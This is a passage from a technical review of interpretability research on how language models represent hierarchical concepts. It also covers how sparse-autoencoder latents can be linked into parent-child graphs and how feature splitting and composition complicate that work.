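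To test orthogonality, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent's vector and its child's refinement direction, which is the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosine was close to 0, but it was far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random concept. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost orthogonal to each other, but subtracting one from another gives a vector that is not orthogonal to either. For example, if the supposed parent is $(1,0)$ and an unrelated child is $(0,1)$, the difference is $(-1,1)$, and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. The cosine is near 0 only if the child's component along the parent's vector is about equal to that vector.

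In Gemma, sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors, as one would expect if both contain "animal". The siblings in the two-dimensional example are orthogonal because their refinements point in opposite directions and cancel the similarity that comes from the shared part, but the refinements in Gemma evidently don't cancel it.

### Would any set of words do?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality and the simplices appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. The article extends their earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a collection of emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred random objects unrelated to the category's name. Both collections produced the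 same patterns as the animal words, and the animal words still produced them when the vectors came from an untrained model.

Their explanation begins with whitening, which can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. The predicted relations then hold for any categories, even arbitrary ones. In the example above, the comma and the full stop are orthogonal, and the vector for "punctuation mark" is their average. If we replace the full stop with the word "Tuesday", the vector for the category "comma or Tuesday" has the same properties. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with three invented subcategories, but they use the sum of the three token vectors as the parent. With unit vectors, the parent's dot product with the refinement is then $1 - 3 = -2$, whereas the argument needs it to be zero. Dividing the sum by three, as Park and colleagues'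 rule for lengths requires, corrects this.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make its token vectors exactly orthogonal. But even random vectors in $n$ dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.02 for $n = 2{,}048$. Golechha and colleagues conclude that near-orthogonality counts as evidence only if the cosine is clearly closer to zero than this.

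The published version of Park and colleagues' paper doesn't cite the objection, but it includes a control relevant to it. With shuffled vectors, the parent and the refinement were still orthogonal, because the child's words are also among the words used to fit the parent. This agrees with what Golechha and colleagues found in an untrained model. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but with shuffled vectors the cosine moved to about −0.2, ten times the typical size for random vectors. So in Gemma, the parent vector for "animal" fits even animal words that weren't used to estimate it, which would not be true of a vector estimated from an arbitrary list of words.

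We learn almost nothing about the model from finding that sibling concepts form a simplex, and no such control changes that. Any three points form a triangle unless they happen to lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions much larger sets of points also form simplices, barring a similar coincidence.

The results for emotions are less damaging to the theory than those for nonsense words. Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to have negative values on the vector for "sadness", because the two are opposites, but the values were around zero. Under Park and colleagues' definition, any word that isn't a sadness word should have a value of zero, whether it is "delight" or "car". The opposition would appear in the difference between the vectors for "joy" and "sadness". Still, as Golechha and colleagues point out, one can't steer a model from sadness to joy by subtracting the sadness vector,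 which is a practical drawback.

### Geometry from word counts

The geometry in Gemma may have a simple origin even if it isn't an artefact of dimension. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near one another. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy share contexts more often than distant ones. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", after correcting for how common each word is.

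For words $i$ and $j$, let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their frequencies and $P_{ij}$ the probability that they appear in the same window of text. Nava and Wyart use the association score

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is zero if the words are independent and positive if they attract each other. Word2vec, a simple method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector, in effect builds its vectors from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. These are the principal components, the directions along which the word vectors vary most. If the score depends only on the distance between two words in the tree, and falls as the distance grows, one can work out the components in advance.

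Take four punctuation marks in two groups: the comma and semicolon, which occur inside sentences, and the full stop and question mark, which end them. Suppose that each mark has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other mark in its group and 0.2 with the marks in the other group. The matrix has these eigenvectors:

| Comma | Semicolon | Full stop | Question mark | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
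|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 | the two groups |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | comma from semicolon |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | full stop from question mark |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because all four marks contribute to it. An embedding with only two dimensions would keep the first two rows, so the comma and semicolon would have the same vector. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for regular trees of any depth.

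They then looked for the pattern in word2vec vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. In both, the second component for a small tree of organisms separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Across many larger trees sampled from WordNet, both sets of vectors matched the predicted components much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. The match in Gemma also held without whitening, so this part of the geometry doesn't depend on the step that Golechha and colleagues criticize.

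Nava and Wyart also built artificial vectors from the fitted relation between distance and co-occurrence alone, and repeated Park and colleagues' measurement on them. Parents were nearly orthogonal to refinement directions, but shuffled parents were not. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, since it also appears in vectors that were not designed for steering.

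Nava and Wyart explain where the geometry could come from, but a structure that arises from word counts may still help the model predict text. Their main tests contain no interventions, so they don't show whether the model uses it. Their theory also applies strictly only to word2vec. For Gemma they show only that the pattern is present, using words with a single meaning in the set and giving each word one parent. Both groups worked with dictionary words, so neither tested punctuation tokens.

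### From reading a hierarchy to changing it

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on how models use concepts. It examines the internal layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Its data cover locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics.

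The method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, starts with a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". The model turns its internal representation of "Osaka" (the child) into one of "Japan" (the parent) through many nonlinear steps, which the researchers approximate with a matrix and a constant vector. They estimate the matrix by measuring how small changes to the child's representation affect the parent's, averaged over examples. They then run the approximation backwards, from parent to child, to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the representations of places. They fit a separate matrix for each domain and each level, such as one for cities to countries and another for countries to regions.

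They report two scores, accuracy and causality. For accuracy, they pick the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's representation and check whether it is right. For causality, they change the representation and check whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. With "Paris is part of", they subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany at every layer, and count a success if Germany becomes more probable than France. They use only facts the model already knows, and test on branches they haven't used for fitting. For locations, they fit on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa.

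| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: causality | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the Llama model, changing the direction usually changed the answer, except for research topics. In Qwen3 14B, the parent of an organism was almost as easy to read from the direction, but changing the direction changed the answer in only 12% of cases. A model therefore does not always use a direction from which the parent can be read. Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may use nonlinear representations. The low score could also mean that their method found the wrong directions, since results depended heavily on the method. In Llama 3.1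 8B, averaging the children of each parent gave directions that identified the right parent for 47% of people but changed the answer for only 10%. The full method identified the right parent for 89% and changed the answer for 65%.

The scores were highest when the matrix had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose representations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The information about parents therefore seems to occupy a small part of the space, and that part differs between domains. When the researchers fitted the matrix on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked. So Llama 3.1 8B doesn't appear to have a single "is a kind of" direction that works for both people and animals.

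Sakata and colleagues find a similar arrangement within each domain, with concepts grouped first by branch and then by depth. When they compared the shapes of these point clouds, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. The representations of the nouns came directly from the model, while the hierarchical points had passed through the fitted matrices, so some of the similarity between hierarchical domains may come from this processing.

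These results don't establish that a parent feature is present whenever its child is. Each level has its own matrix, so the levels can disagree. For Leping, a Chinese city, the decoded chain was India, Eastern Asia, Asia, although India isn't in Eastern Asia. For "dolphin", it was Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, followed by fish. The causality score compares only the old parent with the new one, so it doesn't measure whether moving Paris to Germany leaves it in Europe, or whether moving Osaka to Germany takes it out of Asia.

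### Two candidates for the comma vector

In the two-dimensional example, "the comma vector" can mean the whole, $(1,1)$, or only the refinement, $(0,1)$. The whole contains everything the model represents about a comma, including that it is a punctuation mark, while the refinement contains only what distinguishes a comma from punctuation in general. The cosine similarity between them is 0.71, so a latent that matches one perfectly is a mediocre match for the other.

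Park and colleagues recommend that SAEs represent a specific concept by its refinement, the step from the general concept to the specific one, rather than by its whole vector. The whole vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions and may be hard to separate. The vector for "animal" and the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird" are easier to tell apart. Only the steps are orthogonal to the vector for the more general concept, a property that stepwise encoders such as matching pursuit exploit.

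Which latents should fire on a comma depends on whether the dictionary represents "comma" by its whole vector, $(1,1)$, or only by the refinement, $(0,1)$, which is added to the "punctuation mark" vector, $(1,0)$. With the refinement, both latents should fire, since $(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1)$. With the whole vector, firing both at full strength would give $(2,1)$, which counts the punctuation part twice, so the punctuation latent has to stay off even though every comma is a punctuation mark. A researcher who takes the whole vector as the true one would score this second dictionary's comma latent as perfect, while one who looks for the refinement would find that the latent also includes the punctuation vector.

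The direction a linear probe finds for "comma" can depend on the contrast in its labelled data. A probe trained to distinguish commas from full stops can recover the refinement, $(0,1)$, while one trained to distinguish commas from all other tokens may find the whole vector, $(1,1)$. Interventions that swap one sibling for another can't distinguish between these two representations, because the shared punctuation part cancels. Replacing the full stop with the comma adds $(1,1) - (1,-1) = (0,2)$ if we use the whole vectors, and $(0,1) - (0,-1) = (0,2)$ if we use the refinements.

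## Finding parent and child pairs among learned latents

An SAE with 24,576 latents has about 600 million ordered pairs of latents, too many for a researcher to inspect. Finding parents and children therefore requires a score that a program can compute for every pair. Most scores compare the tokens on which two latents fire, and some compare their decoder directions.

### Activation coverage

The simplest score follows from the definition of a parent, which must be present whenever its child is. Activation coverage is the share of the child latent's firings on which the supposed parent latent also fires:

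$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}}$$

A researcher runs a large sample of text through the model and records which latents fire on each token. The researcher then counts how often each pair of latents fires together and keeps the pairs whose coverage exceeds a threshold such as 0.9.

Suppose that in a sample of 100,000 tokens, a punctuation latent fires on 12,000, a comma latent on 5,000, and both on 4,900. The punctuation latent's coverage of the comma latent is 4,900/5,000 = 0.98, but the coverage in the other direction is only 4,900/12,000 = 0.41, so the punctuation latent is the parent. If the two fired independently, the punctuation latent would fire on 12% of the comma latent's tokens. The actual coverage is about 8 times that, a ratio known as the lift.

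The table compares this case with two in which coverage gives the wrong answer:

| Supposed parent of the comma latent | Its firings | Joint firings | Coverage | Coverage by chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation latent | 12,000 | 4,900 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| Unrelated latent that fires almost everywhere | 95,000 | 4,750 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Punctuation latent that is silent on most commas | 7,200 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

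The unrelated latent passes a threshold of 0.9 by chance. Requiring a lift of at least 2 would exclude it, but would also exclude every real parent that fires on more than half of all tokens. A latent that fires on 95% of tokens can't have a lift above 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if it is a real parent.

In the last row, the punctuation latent now fires on almost no commas because of feature absorption. The model may still represent every comma as a punctuation mark, but the coverage is below the chance rate, so the method misses the pair. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 wouldn't help, because any unrelated latent that fires on more than 2% of tokens would then tend to pass. Searching for pairs that fire together unusually rarely wouldn't work either, because that is also true of the latents for "comma" and "question mark", which are not parent and child.

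### Masked cosine similarity

Coverage counts a barely active parent the same as a strongly active one. Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, uses the latents' values instead. On the set $T_c$ of tokens where the child fires, it is

$$m_c = \frac{\sum_{x \in T_c} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x \in T_c} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x \in T_c} f_c(x)^2}}$$

The mask restricts the calculation to $T_c$. Without it, the punctuation latent's activity on full stops and question marks would lower its similarity to the comma latent. Bricken and colleagues repeated the calculation on the tokens where the other latent fires and kept the larger of the two results. The final score is therefore the same in both directions and doesn't identify which latent is the parent. They determined that from the SAE each latent came from, since they compared latents from smaller and larger SAEs.

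They linked two latents if the score exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to draw. This threshold is lenient. If every latent had the value 1 when it fired and 0 otherwise, the masked similarity $m_c$ would be the square root of the coverage, so 0.4 would correspond to a coverage of only 0.16.

With real-valued activations, the similarity also depends on how the two latents' strengths vary together. If the punctuation latent has the values 1 and 3 on two commas, and the comma latent has 3 and 1, the coverage on these commas is perfect but the similarity is 0.6. A parent that weakens as its child gets stronger gets a lower score. Multiplying all the parent's values by 0.01 leaves the similarity unchanged, so the method can't distinguish a parent that fires faintly on the child's tokens from one that fires strongly.

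Bussmann and colleagues addressed this by scaling the score by the latents' maximum activations. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared versions with and without this scaling, using either the real values or only 0 and 1. The unscaled version with 0 and 1, which ranks a child's possible parents in the same order as coverage does, yielded the most pairs that passed the paper's test for a hierarchy. The scaled version with real values yielded the fewest. The comparison used the paper's own Tree SAEs, which let a latent fire only when its assigned parent fires. This guarantees high coverage for the assigned pairs, so the versions may compare differently in other SAEs.

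### Similarity of decoder directions

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This follows a proposal by Neel Nanda, who argued that training shapes an encoder direction partly to avoid interference from other features, while the decoder direction determines what the latent does when it fires. The calculation uses only the SAEs' weights, so it doesn't require any text.

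Cosine similarity between decoder directions is a reasonable way to find the same latent in two dictionaries, but a poor way to find a parent and its child. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the punctuation vector was $(1,0)$. If the comma latent's decoder direction is the whole comma vector, $(1,1)$, its similarity to the punctuation latent is 0.71. If it is only the refinement, $(0,1)$, the similarity is zero. So the better the dictionary separates "comma" from "punctuation mark", the harder it is to detect the relation from their decoder directions.

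Cao and colleagues measured this in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the absolute cosine similarity between the two decoder directions was 0.060 in a TopK SAE and 0.044 in a Tree SAE. Random directions in the model's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. Some of the pairs were probably spurious, but decoder similarity would still hardly have distinguished the pairs with perfect coverage from random ones.

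### Tracing latents through larger dictionaries

If a general latent in a large SAE no longer fires on commas, a smaller SAE of the same model may still have a latent that does. To find parent and child latents, researchers can therefore train a series of SAEs of increasing width on the same activations. They start with a general latent in a small SAE, look for latents in the next larger one that fire on the same tokens, and repeat the search at each width.

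One such series, which readers can browse online as a tree, covers a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its SAEs have between 30 and 10,000 latents. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female names and on words such as "she", "her" and "girl". The latents that fire alongside it in the SAE with 1,000 latents include one for "Sue" and another for "Lily" and a few similar names. A third looks almost the same as the original latent but often doesn't fire on "Sue" or "Lily". Coverage within the larger SAE could therefore easily miss the link between the "Lily" latent and this general one, but the smaller SAE's latent makes the link visible.

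In the invented example, a punctuation latent from a smaller SAE might fire on 4,900 of the comma latent's 5,000 tokens, even though the larger SAE's punctuation latent fires on only 100 of the 5,000. Coverage would then be 0.98 across the two SAEs, compared with 0.02 within the larger one. The larger SAE would still have no latent that reliably fires on punctuation.

The small SAE can also produce false parents. Because it has too few latents to give each feature its own, it may use a single latent for both punctuation and line breaks. A researcher who compares that latent with those in a larger SAE would find "comma" and "line break" as its children, although the model may have no feature that covers both.

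The tracing also depends on the measure used to match latents. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in a small dictionary that fired on the token "P" at the beginning of words. They identified its more specific versions, which fire on "P" in different contexts, by inspecting the larger dictionary rather than by masked cosine similarity. They did use that measure on latents for technical writing, where some latents split and others merged as the dictionary grew, so the links didn't form a tree.

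### From pairs to a graph

Wittenmayer and colleagues developed a method that turns scores for pairs into a graph of the whole dictionary. Grandien and colleagues applied it to SAEs trained on image models and added steps to clean up the result. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Record the latents' activations on 500,000 images, and discard every latent that is active on fewer than 20 of them, because its coverage would be unreliable.
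2. For each pair, calculate the coverage, giving more weight to images on which the child is strongly active.
3. Draw an arrow from parent to child if the weighted coverage is at least 0.9.
4. Discard parents at the top of the graph that have fewer than five descendants, along with descendants that no remaining top-level parent leads to.
5. Discard latents whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, which is about 300 children in an SAE with 6,144 latents.
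6. Apply a transitive reduction to remove redundant arrows.

The weighted coverage is

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_p(x) > 0,\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)}$$

If the comma latent has the value 1 on the 4,900 tokens it shares with the punctuation latent and 0.1 on the other 100, the weighted coverage is 4,900/4,910, or 0.998. The weighting reduces the influence of the child's weak activations, but the parent's weak activations still count in full.

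Discarding latents with very many children removes those that fire on nearly everything and have no meaning. It would also remove a genuine parent with that many children, so the procedure, not the model, limits how general a parent in the graph can be.

The transitive reduction makes the graph easier to read, but it removes the direct arrow between two latents whenever a longer path connects them. This loses information because links that allow exceptions aren't transitive. A path from "punctuation mark" through "comma" to "comma before a quotation" doesn't guarantee that the first latent covers the last. Only a direct arrow would show that, and the reduced graph looks the same whether or not there was one.

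For a TopK SAE trained on the image model CLIP, the procedure placed about 2,100 of the 6,144 latents in a graph. For an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, it returned an empty graph. Grandien and colleagues think this is because such an SAE rarely activates similar latents together. An empty graph therefore doesn't mean the underlying model has no hierarchy. When they used masked cosine similarity instead of coverage, they got a graph for this SAE, but by their measure of generality the parent was almost never more general than the child.

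A graph allows a child to have more than one parent, but arrows between pairs don't show how the parents combine. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a latent with three parents, one of which responds to the words "appeal" and "appellant". The child was active on only 11%, 38% and 5% of the three parents' respective firings, so no single parent identifies it well. The three together identify it much better, and all three were active at once on over 90% of the child's firings. This joint coverage has to be measured separately, because three parents that are each active on 90% of a child's firings could all be active at once on as little as 70% of them.

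### Unrelated pairs with perfect coverage

Cao and colleagues argue that coverage is necessary for a hierarchy but not sufficient. One of their two examples from Tree SAEs is latent 3098, which fires on about 20% of tokens and has no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Most of the interpretable latents that fire less often had perfect coverage with it, so coverage alone would make it the parent of much of the dictionary.

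They attribute this to how often the latent fires, but frequency can't be the whole explanation. A latent that is active on 20% of tokens would cover 20% of a child's firings by chance. These pairs have perfect coverage, which is a lift of 5, so correcting for chance wouldn't remove them. The Tree SAE's design may also be part of the cause, since any latents it assigned to 3098 would have perfect coverage by construction.

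In the other example, latent 1343 fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Coverage assigned it three children. Two fire on more specific expressions of time, one of them on "Monday". The third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 was weakly active on these words too, and coverage counts any activation above zero, so the pair's coverage was perfect.

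Requiring the parent's value to be above some minimum would remove the political latent, but it would also remove some genuine pairs, because a real parent's value can be low where its child's is high.

Perfect or near-perfect coverage is usually less misleading than this. In a TopK SAE, Cao and colleagues examined five latents that had coverage above 0.98 with the same parent, and all five were related to it in meaning. In a Matryoshka SAE, one of the two such latents they examined was unrelated. These are chosen examples, so they show that the problem occurs in several kinds of SAE but not how common it is.

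### The reconstruction condition

To exclude the unrelated pairs, Cao and colleagues add a second condition, which concerns what the latents contribute to the reconstruction. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of parent and child, and $d_c^*$ the direction of the child's concept in the model's activations, all of length one. The reconstruction score is

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

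The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. In the two-dimensional example, the comma's direction is $(1,1)$, or $(0.71, 0.71)$ when scaled to length one. A punctuation latent with direction $(1,0)$ and a comma latent with the refinement $(0,1)$ each have a dot product of 0.71 with that scaled direction, so the score is 0.71. The time latent contributes little to the direction for political words, so that pair scores low. Similarly, when the researchers ranked all 24,576 latents by similarity to the concept directions of latent 3098's ten best-covered children, 3098 itself came only within the top 20,000.

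Nobody knows the concept's direction $d_c^*$ in advance, so Cao and colleagues train a linear probe for each candidate child latent. The probe learns to distinguish the tokens on which the latent fires from all other tokens, and its weight vector serves as $d_c^*$. Training all these probes takes a lot of compute when the dictionary is large. The method also makes three assumptions about the concept.

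This approach assumes that the child latent fires on the right tokens. If a comma latent doesn't fire on commas in numbers, the probe learns "comma outside a number", and the direction treated as the true one for "comma" represents only the commas that the latent detects.

It also assumes that a single direction can separate the child's tokens from the rest. If the model represents a concept in some other way, there may be no suitable $d_c^*$.

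Finally, the condition only works if the parent helps to distinguish the child's tokens from other tokens, which very general parents don't. Suppose that $(1,0)$ represents "is in English" and is present in all activations, with commas at $(1,1)$, full stops at $(1,-1)$ and other words at $(1,0)$. The coordinate that all tokens share doesn't help to identify commas, so the probe finds $(0,1)$, which has a dot product of zero with the parent. The condition therefore rejects "is in English", just as it rejects a meaningless latent that is always active. If the probe distinguished commas only from full stops, the condition would reject "punctuation mark" for the same reason.

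The child's encoder separates the child's tokens from others, but it can't reliably replace the probe because it may not overlap with the parent's decoder direction. When the punctuation latent handles what all punctuation marks share, the comma latent needs to detect only what distinguishes commas. Its encoder can therefore be $(0,1)$, which is orthogonal to the punctuation latent's decoder direction. Cao and colleagues offer a proof that parent decoders and child encoders are nearly orthogonal in a simplified SAE with two latents. However, their equations constrain the encoders only along the child's concept direction, so near-orthogonality is not the only solution.

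In the experiments, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe, with no minimum for the score. Whether a pair passes therefore depends on the other latents. If a large SAE has six latents for commas in different contexts, they may fill the top five places and exclude the punctuation latent.

Reconstruction can't replace coverage, as the "Monday" latent shows. Its probe was most similar to the latent's own decoder direction. The direction of latent 4002, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent prefixes for numbers, came second, and that of the time latent came third. Judged by direction alone, "numerical prefix" would be a better parent for "Monday" than "time". By coverage, the time latent is the better parent because it fires on the Monday latent's tokens.

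Requiring both conditions still misses pairs whose parent is silent on the child's tokens. If the punctuation latent stops firing on commas and the comma latent's decoder direction becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, the reconstruction score remains 0.71 but the coverage falls to 0.02. The pair then fails, although the model's representation of commas hasn't changed. So the two conditions test whether an SAE's latents behave as a hierarchy, and a failure doesn't show that the model lacks one.

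### Predictive and taxonomic links

Even a reliable link between two latents may mean only that one predicts the other. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report that this was true of nearly all the links they examined. They trained SAEs on two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points during the models' training. They matched latents whose activations correlated from one point to the next, and found 51 in the smaller model that persisted through most of training.

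They then built a graph by coverage, with arrows from latents that fire on more tokens to latents that fire on fewer, so that two latents that cover each other can't each be the other's parent. They set the coverage threshold so that chance would produce at most about ten arrows, and kept an arrow only if it reappeared in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the tokens. They also required a lift above 2, but their published formula divides the coverage by the firing rates of both latents instead of the parent's alone. By that formula, an unrelated pair would pass the lift test if the child fires on fewer than half of all tokens.

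To classify an arrow from A to B, Stecher and colleagues compared the eight tokens that activate each latent most strongly:

$$r(A, B) = \frac{|\text{top-8}(A) \cap \text{top-8}(B)|}{8}$$

The researchers called an arrow taxonomic if at least four of the eight tokens were shared, and predictive otherwise. Of the 916 arrows in the graph around the 51 persistent latents, 99.6% were predictive and about four were taxonomic. On average, the latents shared less than half a token. Of the 3,409 other arrows, 95.2% were predictive. The researchers conclude that the persistent latents predict the contexts in which others fire but don't include them as special cases.

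The test can't support that conclusion, because even an ideal pair would fail it. Suppose one latent fires on every punctuation mark and another on every comma. If the eight tokens are distinct vocabulary items, the two latents can share only the comma and perhaps a few variants. If the tokens are positions in the text, the punctuation latent's eight strongest of 12,000 marks are unlikely to be among the comma latent's eight strongest of 5,000 commas. Either way, the test would classify "punctuation mark" and "comma" as predictive.

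The ratio is also symmetric, with $r(A,B) = r(B,A)$, so it cannot show which latent is the parent. The pairs most likely to pass are near-duplicates, in which neither latent is more general. The researchers also define the arrows as running between layers, and a latent in a later layer may respond most strongly to different tokens than an earlier latent does, even if it represents a special case of the earlier one. They counted only latents active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which excludes most rare and specific children.

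One latent that Stecher and colleagues traced by hand gives a better indication. It responds to words that introduce a sentence's argument, such as "However", "Although" and "Despite". Seven fairly broad latents lie beneath it in the graph, including one for text after a hashtag and one for fragments separated by slashes. The researchers judged that only three of the seven are special cases of the parent, and that the other four are there because of where they occur in text. A single latent can't establish a rate, but the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that inclusion in a very broad latent seldom means that one concept is a kind of the other.

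## Feature splitting and the question of the right level of detail

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a large dictionary replace one general latent from a smaller dictionary. A small SAE may have a single latent for punctuation marks, while a larger SAE has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for the whole class. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines splitting as the case where the specific latents together fire on roughly the same inputs as the general one, but rarely on the same inputs as each other. If the general latent remains but stops firing on some of its cases, researchers call this feature absorption instead.

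To see why a larger SAE would drop the general latent, suppose that a model represents a comma as $p + c$, a full stop as $p + s$ and a question mark as $p + q$, where the four vectors have length one and are at right angles. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all three marks perfectly:

| Decoder directions | Latents needed | Latents active per mark | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, $c$, $s$, $q$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
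| $p+c$, $p+s$, $p+q$, each scaled to length one | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is smaller and sparser and has a lower L1 penalty, so training favours it. Each of its decoder directions still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the punctuation direction $p$, but no latent represents $p$ alone. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the language model may use the general concept, in which case the dictionary is missing one of the model's features.

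### Where the observation came from

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same one-layer model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three such latents, and the largest had many more.

One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent also lowered the scores of other digits as the next token. The researchers think this is because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces, and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text.

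Specific latents can capture real distinctions in what the model predicts. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning texts raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while one for "the" in abstract algebra raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

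Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would be highly specific and close together, and a small dictionary would merge them into broader latents. On this view, the general punctuation latent summarizes several specific features, and losing it in a larger dictionary is an improvement.

### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that may use only $k$ latents. They first train a probe with an L1 penalty on all the latents and pick the $k$ with the largest weights, then train an ordinary probe on those. They score it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects):

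$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They count a split if allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after inspecting cases in which splitting raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". A probe for "starts with L" improved markedly with two latents instead of one. A probe for "starts with N" hardly improved, so by this measure that feature had not split. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splitting was more common in those with a lower L0.

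The measure can miss rare specific features. Suppose commas make up 50% of punctuation marks, full stops 45% and question marks 5%, and each has a latent that fires on every instance of it and nothing else. The probe has an F1 of 0.67 with one latent, 0.974 with two and 1 with three. The third latent adds only 0.026, so the measure would count two latents and miss the one for question marks. The measure can also count absorption as splitting. If a punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, adding the comma latent raises F1 just as it would after a clean split.

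These counts affect how researchers choose other thresholds. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAEs to study the personas of a chat model, cites averages of about 1.5 to 3 latents per feature. It assumes 2.5 for its own SAE, where the number has not been measured, and therefore accepts some latents that fire on only $1/2.5 = 40\%$ of the relevant samples. This works if the latents divide the feature evenly. In the punctuation example, where the division is uneven, it would keep the latents for commas and full stops but discard the one for question marks.

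### Splitting and composition

In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of features that can also occur separately, such as a single latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the L1 penalty encourages latents for common combinations. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the problem in a model with two hidden dimensions.

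The gain in sparsity is the same as for commas. If "red" and "triangle" are orthogonal vectors of length one, two separate latents have values that sum to 2, while a single latent for the combination has a value of 1.41. But composition uses more latents, whereas the split punctuation dictionary needed one fewer than the dictionary that kept the parent. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if each has its own, but nine if each combination does. For ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers are 20 and 100. An SAE has room to compose features only if it has spare latents, which is one reason to expect more composition in larger dictionaries.

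The same latent can be an example of both splitting and composition. A latent for uppercase "L" is one of the latents that "starts with L" splits into, but it also combines "starts with L" with "starts with a capital", neither of which implies the other. A comma latent is different because whatever distinguishes a comma from other punctuation occurs only in punctuation.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

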